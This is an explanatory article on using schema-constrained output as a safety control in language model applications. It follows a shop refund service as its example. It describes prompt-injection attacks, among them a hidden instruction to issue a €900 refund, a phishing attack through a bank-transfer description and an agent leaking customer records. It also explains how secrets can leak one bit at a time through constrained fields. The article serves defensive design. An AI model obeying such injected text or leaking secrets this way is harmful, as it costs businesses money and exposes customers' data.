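# When to use schema-constrained output as a safety control in language model applications

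## What schema-constrained output is and which dangers it bears on

Schema-constrained output is text from a language model that software forces into a fixed form as the model generates it. A schema defines this form by specifying the fields the output must have and the values each field may take. Developers mostly use the technique so that other programs can read the output. It can also serve as a safety control, because a model that can only fill in a form is limited in what it can say or request, even if it makes a mistake or someone manipulates it. How much protection this gives depends heavily on what the form contains, and for some kinds of work it gives almost none.

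A language model application is software that sends text to a language model and shows, stores or acts on the output. For example, an online shop's application might send each customer email to a model and, depending on the output, route the email to a department, answer it, or issue a refund through the shop's payment system. One customer writes that the kettle in order 5512 cost €38 and arrived with a cracked lid, and she asks for her money back.

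If the model answers freely, it might write: "I'm so sorry about the kettle! A cracked lid is certainly not what you paid for. I've arranged a refund of €38, which should reach you within five working days." A person can read this easily, but a program has to work out from the sentences whether a refund is due and how large it is, and the wording will differ with every email. The customer would also read that a refund has been arranged when nobody has issued one yet.

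The same email can instead produce a short record in JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled values that most programming languages can read:

```
{
  "category": "refund",
  "refund_amount": 38.00,
  "needs_human_review": false
}
```

The schema behind this record has three fields. The category is an enum, a field whose value must come from a list the developer wrote in advance: here "refund", "delivery", "product question" or "other". The refund amount must be a number, and the review field must be true or false. All three fields are required, and no others are allowed. Ordinary code then reads the record and pays the customer if the category is "refund" and the review field is false. The record no longer includes an apology. If the shop wants to write back, it can send a template written by a member of staff, or the developer can add a free-text field. That field may hold any string,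 so it brings back much of the danger that the other three remove.

### Three ways to get structure

The simplest way to get such a record is to describe the three fields in the prompt and request only JSON. The model usually complies. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which announced the company's version of the feature, reports results from a test with complicated schemas. An older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40% of the time, while a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to understand schemas reached 93%. Both models are long out of date, and three fields are much easier than the test's schemas, so a current model would probably get the shop's record right nearly every time. But the prompt doesn't guarantee the format, and a hostile email can contain instructions to produce something else, written in the same language the developer used.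 Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, still warns of malformed JSON, missing fields and inconsistent types "even with careful prompting".

A developer can also check the output afterwards and retry if it fails, which was the usual workaround before 2024. As long as the code discards every failure, no record that breaks the schema reaches the payment system. But the model may never produce a valid record, and each retry takes time and costs money.

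The remaining way is to enforce the schema during generation. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema at each step. With constrained decoding added, the GPT-4o model that had scored 93% scored 100%. OpenAI tells developers in its current guide that they need not worry about a missing required field or a value outside a fixed set of options, unless the model refuses for safety reasons or a length limit cuts the output short.

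Schema-constrained output is easy to confuse with "JSON mode", which OpenAI introduced in 2023. JSON mode aims to produce valid JSON of any shape, so it can return a record with the wrong fields. Accounts differ on whether the JSON is always valid. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in a note headed *OpenAI*, wrote that JSON mode usually returned valid JSON but came with no guarantee, whereas OpenAI's guide now says that it ensures valid JSON. In either case, JSON mode does not restrict the model to the developer's list of categories, which is the restriction that matters for safety.

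Asking guarantees nothing, checking guarantees that any record passed on has the right form, and forcing guarantees (with those exceptions) that the model produces such a record at the first attempt. As safety controls, checking and forcing differ less than vendors suggest, because the same set of records can reach the payment code under both. Forcing causes less delay and also improves availability, since an attacker who keeps the model from producing a valid record can leave a checker with nothing to pass on. Both guarantee only the form of the record, not that €38 is the right amount.

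### Prompt injection and untrusted content

Every email the shop receives is untrusted content, meaning text that may have been written by someone other than the developer or the users, who here are the shop's staff. This matters because models don't reliably keep instructions and data apart. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary arrangement as F(p‖d), where the developer's prompt p and the outside data d go into the model F as one continuous string. If d contains a command, the model may carry it out. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it depart from its task. For example, the kettle email could end with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to record the refund as €900 and note that no review is necessary.

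Jacob and colleagues' definition of injection excludes simply lying to the model. If a customer claims that an intact lid is cracked, the model still does the task it was given, but with false information.

Attackers already send emails of the first kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports examples from the security company Barracuda. One was an invoice with a hidden block that told the AI summarising it to list a change to the vendor's payment details as a fake priority action. Barracuda also analysed a phishing campaign that carried hidden instructions, but did not say how widespread it was.

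In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. The sites' own operators had planted about four fifths of them. In a wider collection that included two more sources, many of the instructions served to protect content or expose AI crawlers. When the researchers tested planted instructions on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text.

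That low figure probably understates the risk to a service that hands out money. Nearly all the planted instructions were blunt orders to drop the current task, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the attacks that work best in practice are closer to social engineering. One of its examples, an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, posed as a routine follow-up about restructuring. The email told the assistant it was fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time with one user request.

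The attacker need not be the person who writes to the shop. Many applications use retrieval, which means they search a store of documents and add the results to the model's input. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that the software usually turns the query into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, fetches the documents whose numbers lie closest, and lets the model act on the query and the documents together. To answer a question about the kettle, the shop's service might fetch the product page along with old support tickets and customer reviews written by strangers. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, a 2026 paper on retrieval chatbots, points out that an instruction planted in a single review can affect every later customer whose question brings up that review, and that a filter that inspects only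 the incoming message will miss it.

The security firm Blue41 tested the AI assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank, and found that an attacker could use it for phishing. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the attack in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. The attacker sends the victim two cents and writes instructions in the description field of the transfer. When the victim later asks the assistant for recent transactions, the assistant retrieves the description along with everything else, and the trusted banking app delivers a phishing message. This is a vendor's account of its own work, but the attack it describes requires only an ordinary transfer and a routine request from the victim.

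Filters and better training make such attacks rarer. For design purposes, however, Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends the harsher assumption that anyone who gets text into the model's input completely controls its output, including any actions the model can request. Under that assumption, the shop's developer needs to know what the model could still emit if a stranger controlled it, and a schema defines this fairly exactly.

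### Which dangers a schema can bear on

Injection is only one cause of failure, since models also fail without an attacker. The dangers for the email service, grouped by what goes wrong, are as follows.

| Danger | In the email service | Can a schema bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable output | The payment code receives a chatty paragraph | Yes, almost completely |
| An action nobody allowed | The model requests a €900 refund or a change of bank details | Partly: it removes actions that have no field, and leaves the rest open to misuse |
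| Leaked data | A reply contains another customer's address | Largely, if there is no free-text field; otherwise hardly |
| A false answer | A late parcel goes down as a refund case | Hardly: a wrong value can fit the schema |
| Harmful prose | The customer receives an abusive or fraudulent reply | Only if the application can do without model-written prose |

The schema prevents many unauthorised actions but leaves a serious gap. With the three-field record, the model cannot request that an account be closed, a mailbox forwarded or bank details changed, but it can still request a refund. It may do so by mistake. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, describes an agent offering a refund it shouldn't as an example of misunderstanding. The model may also be following an instruction in an email, and a record with the category "refund", the amount 900 and the review field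 set to false fits the schema.

A cap on the amount would help, but the schema may not be able to enforce one. Anthropic's documentation lists minimum and maximum values among the features its version does not support, so the shop's payment code has to enforce the cap. OpenAI's 2026 article on resisting injection describes a similar approach, comparing AI customer support agents with human ones. The company expects customers to mislead some agents of either kind, and relies on deterministic systems (ordinary code with fixed rules) to limit the refunds agents can give.

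The design-patterns paper that Willison discusses, by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, has a stricter rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The shop's service breaks this rule even with its schema, because the model that reads the email also fills in the field that determines whether a human reviews the refund.

Whether a model can leak data depends mostly on the form of its output. The security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey, connected it to a test copy of the customer database Salesforce, and attacked it. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the agent gave up whole customer records. The test involved no real customer data, and according to *Pwn the Enterprise*, the attackers' own account, the injection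 they used no longer works. A model limited to a schema with no field for names or addresses would have had nowhere to put them. The schema protects the data only if it covers every output the model can send. A model that can also write emails or search queries in its own words can leak the data through them.

A schema can't prevent most false answers. When OpenAI launched the feature, it said the model may still make mistakes within the values. In the Bunq attack, the harm was in the sentences the customer read. A schema can block harmful prose by leaving no field for free text, but an assistant that writes its own sentences needs such a field. The shop can avoid the problem by sending templates, but its replies will be stiffer.

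### From reliability feature to security measure

Schemas first addressed the danger of unreadable output. Open-source tools such as jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp could already constrain the output of models with downloadable weights when OpenAI offered the feature for its own models on 6 August 2024. Anthropic followed with a public beta on 14 November 2025. Its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) presents the feature purely as a way to improve reliability, with fewer parsing errors, failed tool calls and retries. In May 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, had already proposed using schemas for security. A model with no power to act would read the untrusted content, and constrained decoding would hold its answers to a schema, so that an injection could achieve less. *SPA* (2026), a more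 recent agent design, also isolates a model in this way and requires its output to fit a JSON schema. OpenAI's guide for agent developers now recommends schemas between the steps of an agent's work, because they remove the free text in which an attacker could smuggle instructions or data. It adds that structured outputs and isolation "greatly reduce, but don't fully remove" the risk.

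## How the constraint is enforced and where the guarantee stops

Constrained decoding happens outside the model. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it does when answering freely. A separate program, the enforcement engine, then limits which of those tokens can be selected.

The engine can't work from the schema directly, so the service has to translate it first. According to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*, a guide to running models on Amazon's cloud, the application sends the schema with its request, and the service returns an error if the schema contains an unsupported feature. Otherwise, the service compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings of characters are valid output. It keeps the grammar for later requests, so they are faster than the first. For the shop's record, the grammar requires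 an opening brace, the field name "category", a colon, one of four strings, and so on up to the closing brace.

As the model writes, the engine tracks how far the text has got through the grammar. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) states the exact rule for the next token: the engine should allow a token if some sequence of later tokens could still turn the text into a complete, valid output. To apply this rule, the engine has to keep track of open brackets. In a grammar for sums such as (1+2)+3, a closing bracket may follow "(1" but not "1", which has no open bracket to close. The engine has to track open braces in JSON for the same reason. It may let the model stop only when the text so far is a complete output.

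Tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar, which makes enforcement harder. A single token may contain the whole word "true", only the letters "tru", or several closing brackets. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the vocabulary at 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. Testing every token from scratch at every step would be too slow, so engines take shortcuts, some of which affect security.

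Once the engine knows which tokens fit, it sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

```
q(v) = p(v) / Z     if token v is allowed
q(v) = 0            if it is not

Z = the sum of p(u) over all allowed tokens u
```

Here p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, and q(v) is the probability after masking. Suppose the shop uses a model to decide a refund request, and the whole output must be "approve", "deny" or "escalate". For simplicity, assume that each word is one token and that the model gives nonzero probability to only one other token, "I", which would begin an ordinary sentence.

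| First token | Model's probability | Fits the schema? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| approve | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| deny | 0.15 | Yes | 0.30 |
| escalate | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |

The probabilities of the three allowed tokens add up to 0.50, so Z is 0.50 and dividing by it doubles each of them. The software then picks a token from the new distribution in the usual way. The model's most probable first token is no longer available, even if it would have begun the sentence "I can't tell from this email", so a schema can force an answer where none fits.

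Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed answers, so "approve" is still twice as likely as "deny" afterwards. The engine doesn't check which allowed answer is right. If a hostile email moved the model's probabilities for the three words to 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01, a correctly working engine would turn them into 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Masking also proceeds one token at a time, which *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes as myopic, and it can pull the output away from what the model would otherwise have written.

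### Engines that accept forbidden output

The engine gives every blocked token a probability of exactly zero. If it makes no mistakes, no email, however persuasive, can make the model output a fifth category. No filter for suspicious emails can guarantee that. Several engines do make mistakes, however, so they don't provide this guarantee.

Bhat and colleagues call an engine sound if every token it allows leaves a route to valid output, and complete if it never blocks a token that has such a route. An incomplete engine lowers quality somewhat because it rules out good answers, but an unsound one breaks the guarantee of valid output. The researchers gave a computer-checked proof that the algorithm of one engine, GreatGramma, is both sound and complete under stated assumptions. One assumption concerns whitespace and may fail for languages such as Python and YAML, where spacing affects meaning.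 The work also exposed a bug in the algorithm as originally published, which could let the model stop partway through an element of the text. Other engines have worse problems. Syncode, for example, saves time by considering only the first two grammar units in each token, and Li and colleagues note that it accepts some invalid tokens as a result.

The proof starts from a grammar, but developers write schemas. If the schema is translated into the wrong grammar, even a flawless engine will enforce the wrong rules. *DConstrain* (2026) found errors of this kind in XGrammar, an open-source engine. The test used 305 schemas that the paper's own compiler had rejected because of two features, "oneOf", which requires exactly one of several alternatives to hold, and "allOf", which requires all of them to hold. XGrammar's strict mode accepted 298 of the schemas. For 124 of these, a search found at least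 one complete JSON text that the engine accepted but the schema forbade. For example, one schema explicitly required an object (a record with named fields), but the engine accepted a bare 0.

The researchers picked these schemas for their difficulty, so 124 out of 298 is not a general failure rate. They also did not measure how often a model would write such a text. But their search was limited, so the true number of faulty translations may be higher.

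*JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a broader but older comparison. It ran four open-source engines through the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, most of which test a single feature. The table counts the categories in which each engine failed at least once in the way described.

| Engine | Could not compile a schema | Accepted forbidden output |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 1 |
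| llama.cpp | 37 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 38 |

XGrammar compiled nearly all the schemas but enforced much less of what they specified. This can be a reasonable trade for a developer who only wants readable data, and *JSONSchemaBench* treats it as a legitimate strategy if the engine's makers are open about it, because the model may produce valid output even where nothing forces it to. That reasoning doesn't apply to security, because a prompt injection lets the attacker control what the model produces where the schema isn't enforced. When an engine rejects a schema instead, the developer at least learns that the engine can't enforce it.

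Commercial providers were more cautious about which schemas they accepted. On the hardest set of schemas from GitHub, OpenAI's service accepted only 9%, but its output complied with those schemas every time. XGrammar accepted 69%, and its output was valid for 28% of the full set. The two ran with different models, so the engines alone don't explain the gap.

None of this should worry the shop much, because its schema has three flat fields and uses neither "oneOf" nor "allOf". The engines do well on simpler schemas. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced valid output 79% to 93% of the time without enforcement, and 100% of the time with either XGrammar or Outlines. A schema that serves as a safety control should therefore be plain, with required fields, basic types and short lists of options. A developer who runs the engine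 in-house can also test before launch whether it rejects a few forbidden records.

### Exceptions in the providers' documentation

Even with a perfect engine, a commercial service may return output that breaks the schema. Providers list most of the ways this can happen, and the lists are worth reading because some of these failures produce no error.

**Refusals.** If the model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic marks such a response with the stop reason "refusal" but still returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, so code that checks only the status will miss it. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. In either case, the shop has no decision about the refund, and a member of staff should read the email. Anthropic also warns that a schema field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends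 asking for a short explanation instead.

**Cut-off output.** Every request has a limit on the number of tokens, and a response that reaches it simply stops. Anthropic gives the stop reason as "max_tokens", while one of OpenAI's interfaces marks the response "incomplete" and does the same if a content filter halts generation. The shop might receive this:

```
{"category": "refund", "refund_amount": 38.00
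```

An ordinary JSON parser correctly rejects the fragment. But if the developer has added a routine that repairs broken JSON, adding the missing brace produces a readable record with no review field. If the payment code treats a missing review field as false, the shop pays without human review. The safe response is to discard the fragment and, if the shop wants to retry, request the whole record again with a higher limit.

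Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of enum values. The shop's list contains "product question", but the model might return "product Question", and the response would still finish normally, with no error or special stop reason. Code should therefore ignore case when it compares these values, and no two options should differ only in capitalisation. The way the code handles unrecognised values also matters, because if it issues a refund by default, a stray capital could trigger a refund by mistake.

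**Unsupported features.** Each provider supports a different part of the schema language. For example, AWS and Anthropic don't support a maximum on a number, but OpenAI does, except with fine-tuned models. Providers also reject some real schemas entirely. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested a schema for extracting data from résumés that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected in their structured modes, although models given the same schema in the prompt produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts.

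Developers can see when a schema is rejected, but some of the helper libraries that Anthropic supplies for calling its models can remove a limit without raising an error. If the shop's schema says that a refund may not exceed €100, these helpers remove the limit before sending the schema and write it into the field's description instead. The cap then reaches the model only as advice, and decoding does not enforce it. Many of the helpers check the response against the original limit afterwards, but at least one does not. The Java helper rejects the unsupported limit. A developer who sees no error could easily believe that the service enforces the cap.

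Anthropic states that the grammar applies only to Claude's direct output, not to its thinking (the working that some models write before they answer), tool calls or tool results. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, such as one that looks up an order. The thinking remains free text, so an application that displays it or passes it to another program exposes unconstrained text alongside the constrained answer. Tool results come from outside the model, and the schema does not filter them. Tool calls need a separate setting, strict tool use, which applies a schema to the values the model sends to the function.

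Anthropic limits a request to 20 strict tools and advises developers who hit the complexity limits to make tools strict only where a violation would cause real problems. For safety, those are the tools that can spend money, send messages or change records.

### Failing safely

Both OpenAI and AWS present the feature as a way to avoid writing validation code. OpenAI lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" as a benefit, though the same guide includes sample code for handling refusals and cut-off output. The advice is reasonable for convenience but wrong for safety, because validating a short record in ordinary code takes very little time and catches translation errors, dropped limits and missing fields, whether or not the provider has documented them.

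The application should read the stop reason first and go no further unless the model finished normally. It should then check the record against the full original schema, including any limits the provider couldn't enforce, using a standard validator that runs separately from the engine. After that come the rules that no schema can hold, such as whether the order exists and whether the shop has already refunded it. For the shop's refund branch, the logic looks like this:

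```
if the model finished normally
   and the record passes the full schema
   and the category is "refund"
   and the review field is present and false
   and the order exists and has no earlier refund
   and the amount is within the shop's cap:
       pay the refund
otherwise:
       pay nothing and pass the email to a person
```

The payment sits behind a list of conditions that must all hold, and every other case, including those the developer never thought of, ends with no money leaving the shop. If the code instead looked for known problems and paid when it found none, each new kind of failure would become a payment. (Emails in the other three categories would have branches of their own.)

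Doing nothing means that a customer with a cracked kettle lid waits longer for her money. An attacker could exploit this with a very long email, which might push the output past its limit and leave a colleague to handle it, but the attacker would achieve only a delay. One or two retries are sensible after a cut-off response, but they need a cap because an attacker could otherwise run up the bill with a single email. If failures suddenly rise, somebody should look at the emails that caused them.

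### The wording of a schema as an instruction

The model also reads the schema that restricts its output. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) explaining the expected format, and OpenAI tells developers to give fields clear names and descriptions to improve the results. Field names also affect the output because JSON puts each name before its value. When the model chooses true or false, the words "needs_human_review" are already part of the text it is continuing.

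Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, measured how much the wording of a field name matters. Seven open models solved maths problems and returned a record with two fields, one for the working and one for the answer. In the baseline, the first field was called "steps". In the comparison, its name was a full instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. The prompt, field types and field order stayed the same, and XGrammar enforced both schemas.

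On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the new field name raised accuracy for five of the seven models and lowered it for two. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. When Le put the instruction in both the prompt and the field name, Llama-3.2-3B rose to 68.5%, above its baseline, so wording in one place changes the effect of wording in the other.

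On harder problems, most of the differences were too small to separate from chance, and one model's result on GSM8K reversed when Le made its sampling more random. The models are small, the task is arithmetic rather than refunds, and Le compared only two names, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a customer email service. The experiment still establishes that two schemas with the same structure can lead to different answers, and that a developer can't predict from the wording alone which one will do better.

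For the shop, renaming "needs_human_review" to "looks_suspicious" wouldn't change the permitted values, but it might change how often the model returns true. The developer should therefore test a renamed field as carefully as a new prompt. Field descriptions need the same testing, because a description such as "set to true if the customer seems upset" is an instruction to the model wherever it is stored.

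This becomes a security matter when an application builds its schema while running. The shop might have the model pick from a list of products generated from a catalogue in which outside sellers write the product names. A seller could then put an instruction in a product name, where the model treats it as part of the developer's schema. Privacy is a separate concern. Anthropic caches schemas apart from messages, with weaker protection for health data, and tells customers to keep patient information out of field names and listed values. Users and retrieved text should never supply any part of the schema, because whoever writes it both instructs the model and limits its output.

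## What each kind of field lets through

Even if the shop's schema is plain, the engine enforces it without errors, and nobody outside the shop helped write it, an attacker who controls the model can still choose every value in the record. What the attacker gains depends on whether each field can carry an instruction that a later model would follow, and whether it can carry a secret out of the application. A free-text field can do both, so the two risks are easy to confuse. A yes/no field can't carry an instruction, but it can leak a secret one bit at a time.

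Instructions in a record are a risk when another model reads it. If the shop adds a free-text summary field and a second model uses it to draft the reply, an email containing a prompt injection can put commands for the second model into the summary. Secrets can leak even if no other model is involved, because an outsider may see the record or its effects. For example, a customer who receives a refund of €38 can work out all three values in the record without seeing it.

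### Fields that can carry an instruction

Jacob and colleagues let a model that reads untrusted content pass on integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and fixed choices. They reason that a command needs freely chosen text, which numbers don't provide, and that a yes/no value is equivalent to 0 or 1. A fixed choice contains text, but the developer has vetted every option, so the attacker can only pick among harmless phrases.

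*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) adds dates to the list. Its system hides the parts of a web page that strangers may have written from the browsing agent, and lets the agent ask a separate model questions about them whose answers must be of a set type. If a forum post tells readers to log in again at a malicious address, the post may well deceive the separate model, but that model can't fit the address into a date or a yes/no answer. In one version, the separate model may also answer in text, which reaches the agent only after the user approves it.

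A string field with a length limit can still hold language that a model can read. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an isolated model convert the documentation into a strictly formatted description, with method names of at most 30 characters, for example. They think an injection would be unlikely to survive this. Willison doubts it, and imagines a method called "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which alludes to a command that deletes files without asking. He offers this as a possibility, not a tested attack, but the name fits the limit at 29 characters and a model can read it as easily as a sentence.

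Numbers aren't automatically safe either, because a series of them can spell words. In ASCII, a standard code that gives each character a number, the list 82, 69, 70, 85, 78, 68 spells REFUND. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short to prevent what they call decoding attacks, but they don't limit the size of a single integer. Integers need a limit too, since a 200-digit integer has room for 100 letters at two digits each. This attack is much less likely to work than plain words, because the later model would have to recognise the code and decode it before the message could influence it. Still, no refund or review score needs 200 digits, so the limit wouldn't exclude any legitimate values.

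### Measuring how much a field can carry

For secrets, the type of a field matters less than the number of values it allows. The capacity of a field is the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits:

```
capacity = log2(number of allowed values)
```

A yes/no field can carry at most 1 bit, enough to answer one yes/no question about a secret. Each additional bit of capacity doubles the number of possible messages.

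| Field | Allowed values | Capacity | Can it carry an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2 | 1 bit | No |
| One of eight choices | 8 | 3 bits | Only if the developer's list contains one |
| Score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 bits | No |
| Date within one year | 365 | about 8.5 bits | No |
| Ten scores from 0 to 10 | 11^10 (about 26 billion) | about 35 bits | Hardly |
| 30-character name (letters, digits, underscores) | 63^30 | about 179 bits | Yes |
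| 200-digit integer | about 10^200 | about 664 bits | Only in code |
| 280-character string over 64 symbols | 64^280 | 1,680 bits | Yes |

The integer can carry more than three times as much information as the short name, although the name is far more likely to work as a command. A developer who worries only about injection might allow the integer, which could then leak a large amount of secret data.

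The capacity of a record, in bits, is the sum of the capacities of its fields, because the numbers of allowed values multiply. In a shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues designed, an isolated model reads each product review and scores from 0 to 10 how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Each review can therefore pass on up to about 7 bits, and five reviews about 35.

In the shop's own record, the category carries 2 bits and the review field 1 bit. The schema allows any number as the refund amount, so that field has unlimited capacity. A cap on refunds that protects the shop's money also limits that capacity. If the payment code accepts only whole cents from €0.00 to €100.00, there are 10,001 possible amounts, or about 13.3 bits, and the whole record carries about 16.3 bits.

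These figures describe the worst case, in which the attacker controls the output completely. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses capacity to limit what a manipulated model can leak in each request. It notes that if the channel has no noise, developers can find the capacity by counting the reachable outputs, without estimating how likely each one is. The paper also cites the rule that later processing can't add information. Code can therefore reduce a field's capacity by rounding or rejecting values, as long as nothing else receives the original value.

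When counting capacity, it is easy to miss the length of lists, the presence of optional fields and the order of items. *Trident* (2026), a research design for agents whose tasks depend on untrusted content, counts these wherever the schema leaves them open. Raw JSON can carry still more information, because the same amount can be written as 38, 38.0 or 3.8e1, with any number of spaces around it. The shop's code should therefore read the values and build a new record from them before passing anything on. Whether a query succeeded also conveys information, which *Trident* counts as one bit unless untrusted content could not have affected the result.

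### Ordering types by capacity

Costa and colleagues include capacity in the rules that decide what an agent may do. Their system, FIDES, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a decision based partly on a customer's email counts as untrusted. A typical policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if all the data that influenced it is trusted.

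Applied strictly, that policy would stop the shop's service from ever acting on an email. FIDES therefore adds the type of the data to its label and orders the types by how much they can carry:

```
yes/no  <  fixed choice of "a", "b" or "c"  <  string
```

Yes/no values and fixed choices carry a limited amount of information, while a string can carry any amount. Combining a yes/no value with a string gives the type "string", just as combining trusted with untrusted data gives "untrusted".

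Suppose the shop's agent has an isolated model read the email and asks it whether the customer wants a refund. FIDES would label the answer "untrusted, public, yes/no", and the policy may accept that label for an action because the answer carries at most one bit of influence from the email to the agent. If the agent asks for a summary of the complaint instead, the label is "untrusted, public, string", and the policy can bar the summary from any place that requires trusted data.

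In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The assistant receives a yes/no answer on whether any of them does. A second query extracts the details, which go into the calendar through a variable whose contents the assistant never sees. Untrusted content still affects the decision to create an event, so this breaks the strict rule. Costa and colleagues relax the rule here because a single yes/no value is unlikely to produce an injection.

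That is a good argument about instructions, but a value's type doesn't show what the value will be used to decide. In the shop's record, one bit determines whether a person checks a payment, and *Trident* warns that even one bit can select a harmful action if the policy permits that action. The order is also coarse, because a choice from a list of a million customers ranks below a string even though it carries 20 bits. The published tests of FIDES don't show how well the ordering works, because Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding, which they considered unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks.

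### Small leaks add up

A field's capacity limits how much one answer can reveal, but an attacker can usually get more than one answer. Suppose someone at the shop has put a 128-bit key in the model's instructions. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction to choose "delivery" if the first bit of the key is 0 and "product question" if it is 1. The shop answers each category with a different template, so the reply reveals the bit. The next email asks for the second bit, and after 128 emails the attacker has the whole key, even though every record fitted the schema.

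With a different template for each of the four categories, 64 emails would be enough. An attacker can extract a four-digit PIN with 14 yes/no answers, because 14 bits distinguish 16,384 possibilities and there are only 10,000 PINs. The model may occasionally get an answer wrong, but the attacker can ask again.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) expresses this trade-off as a formula for the minimum number of queries an attacker needs:

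```
N_min = log(1/ε) / I
```

Here ε is the error rate the attacker will tolerate, and I is the average amount of information that one answer reveals about the target. Halving the leak per answer doubles the number of queries the attacker needs. In experiments on seven language models, which included attempts to extract hidden system prompts, the number of queries followed this relation closely. Showing attackers the model's thinking or its token probabilities raised the leak by about half a bit per query. It also cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak, an attack that makes a model break its own safety rules, from thousands to tens. The paper studies attacks on language models in general, but this result gives the shop another reason to hide the model's thinking, which the schema doesn't cover.

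A schema slows a leak but doesn't stop it. The shop can use the extra time to limit how many emails it processes from one sender and to investigate odd repetitions. Keeping secrets out of the model's input is much better, because no number of answers can reveal a key the model never received.

*Trident* limits the running total directly. An administrator sets one budget, β, for what the planning model may learn from untrusted content through typed answers, and another, σ, for signals such as success and failure. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) visible sequences of proposals, replies and actions. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the sequence. The proof is computer-checked, but the limit loosens quickly, because 20 bits allow about a million sequences. On a benchmark of tasks that depend on untrusted content, the median run used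 19 to 26 bits of β, depending on the model. The budgets in the main tests were too large to take effect, so they can't explain why the system resisted attacks. The budgets measure how far an attacker can steer the agent, and *Trident* leaves the metering of leaked secrets to future work.

An agent can reveal a secret through its actions even if it never writes the secret into a field. In an example from *Trident*, an assistant accepts a meeting invitation, and the sender learns that the user is free at that time. Costa and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover such leaks. It prevents the agent from copying secret data to a public place, but someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's choices. To rule that out, they would essentially have to forbid every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything secret, which they consider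 too restrictive. Five steps with eight possible actions each allow 32,768 sequences, enough to encode 15 bits, even if no action has any fields.

### Choosing from a list of actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the action-selector pattern, in which the model only translates a request into one or more actions from a list written in advance. The results never return to the model. They compare the model to a switch statement, which is code that runs one of several prepared branches depending on a value. In their customer service example, the model can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings page for passwords or payment details.

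They call agents of this kind immune to prompt injection, which is true for any text the actions return, because the model never sees it. But the shop's model reads a stranger's email to choose the action, so an injection in the email can still determine the choice. In this case, the pattern is safe only if every action on the list would be harmless no matter who picked it. Sending a tracking link to the address on file is harmless, and so is handing the email to a member of staff. Paying a refund is not, unless ordinary code checks the claim independently. Sending the link to an address that the model copies from the email is also unsafe, because it puts a free-text field back into the action.

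The pattern suits a help desk with a few common requests much better than open-ended work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer. They conclude that most of the effort moves into designing the commands, and that the assistant mostly loses the flexible searching that made a model worth using. A customer service bot built this way can also refuse a harmless request that its developers didn't anticipate.

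### Grammars for commands

A grammar can allow more variety than a list of actions while still excluding most of a command language. The following one admits only a narrow kind of query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```
query  ::= "SELECT " column " FROM orders WHERE order_id = " id
column ::= "status" | "item" | "delivery_date"
id     ::= digit digit digit digit
```

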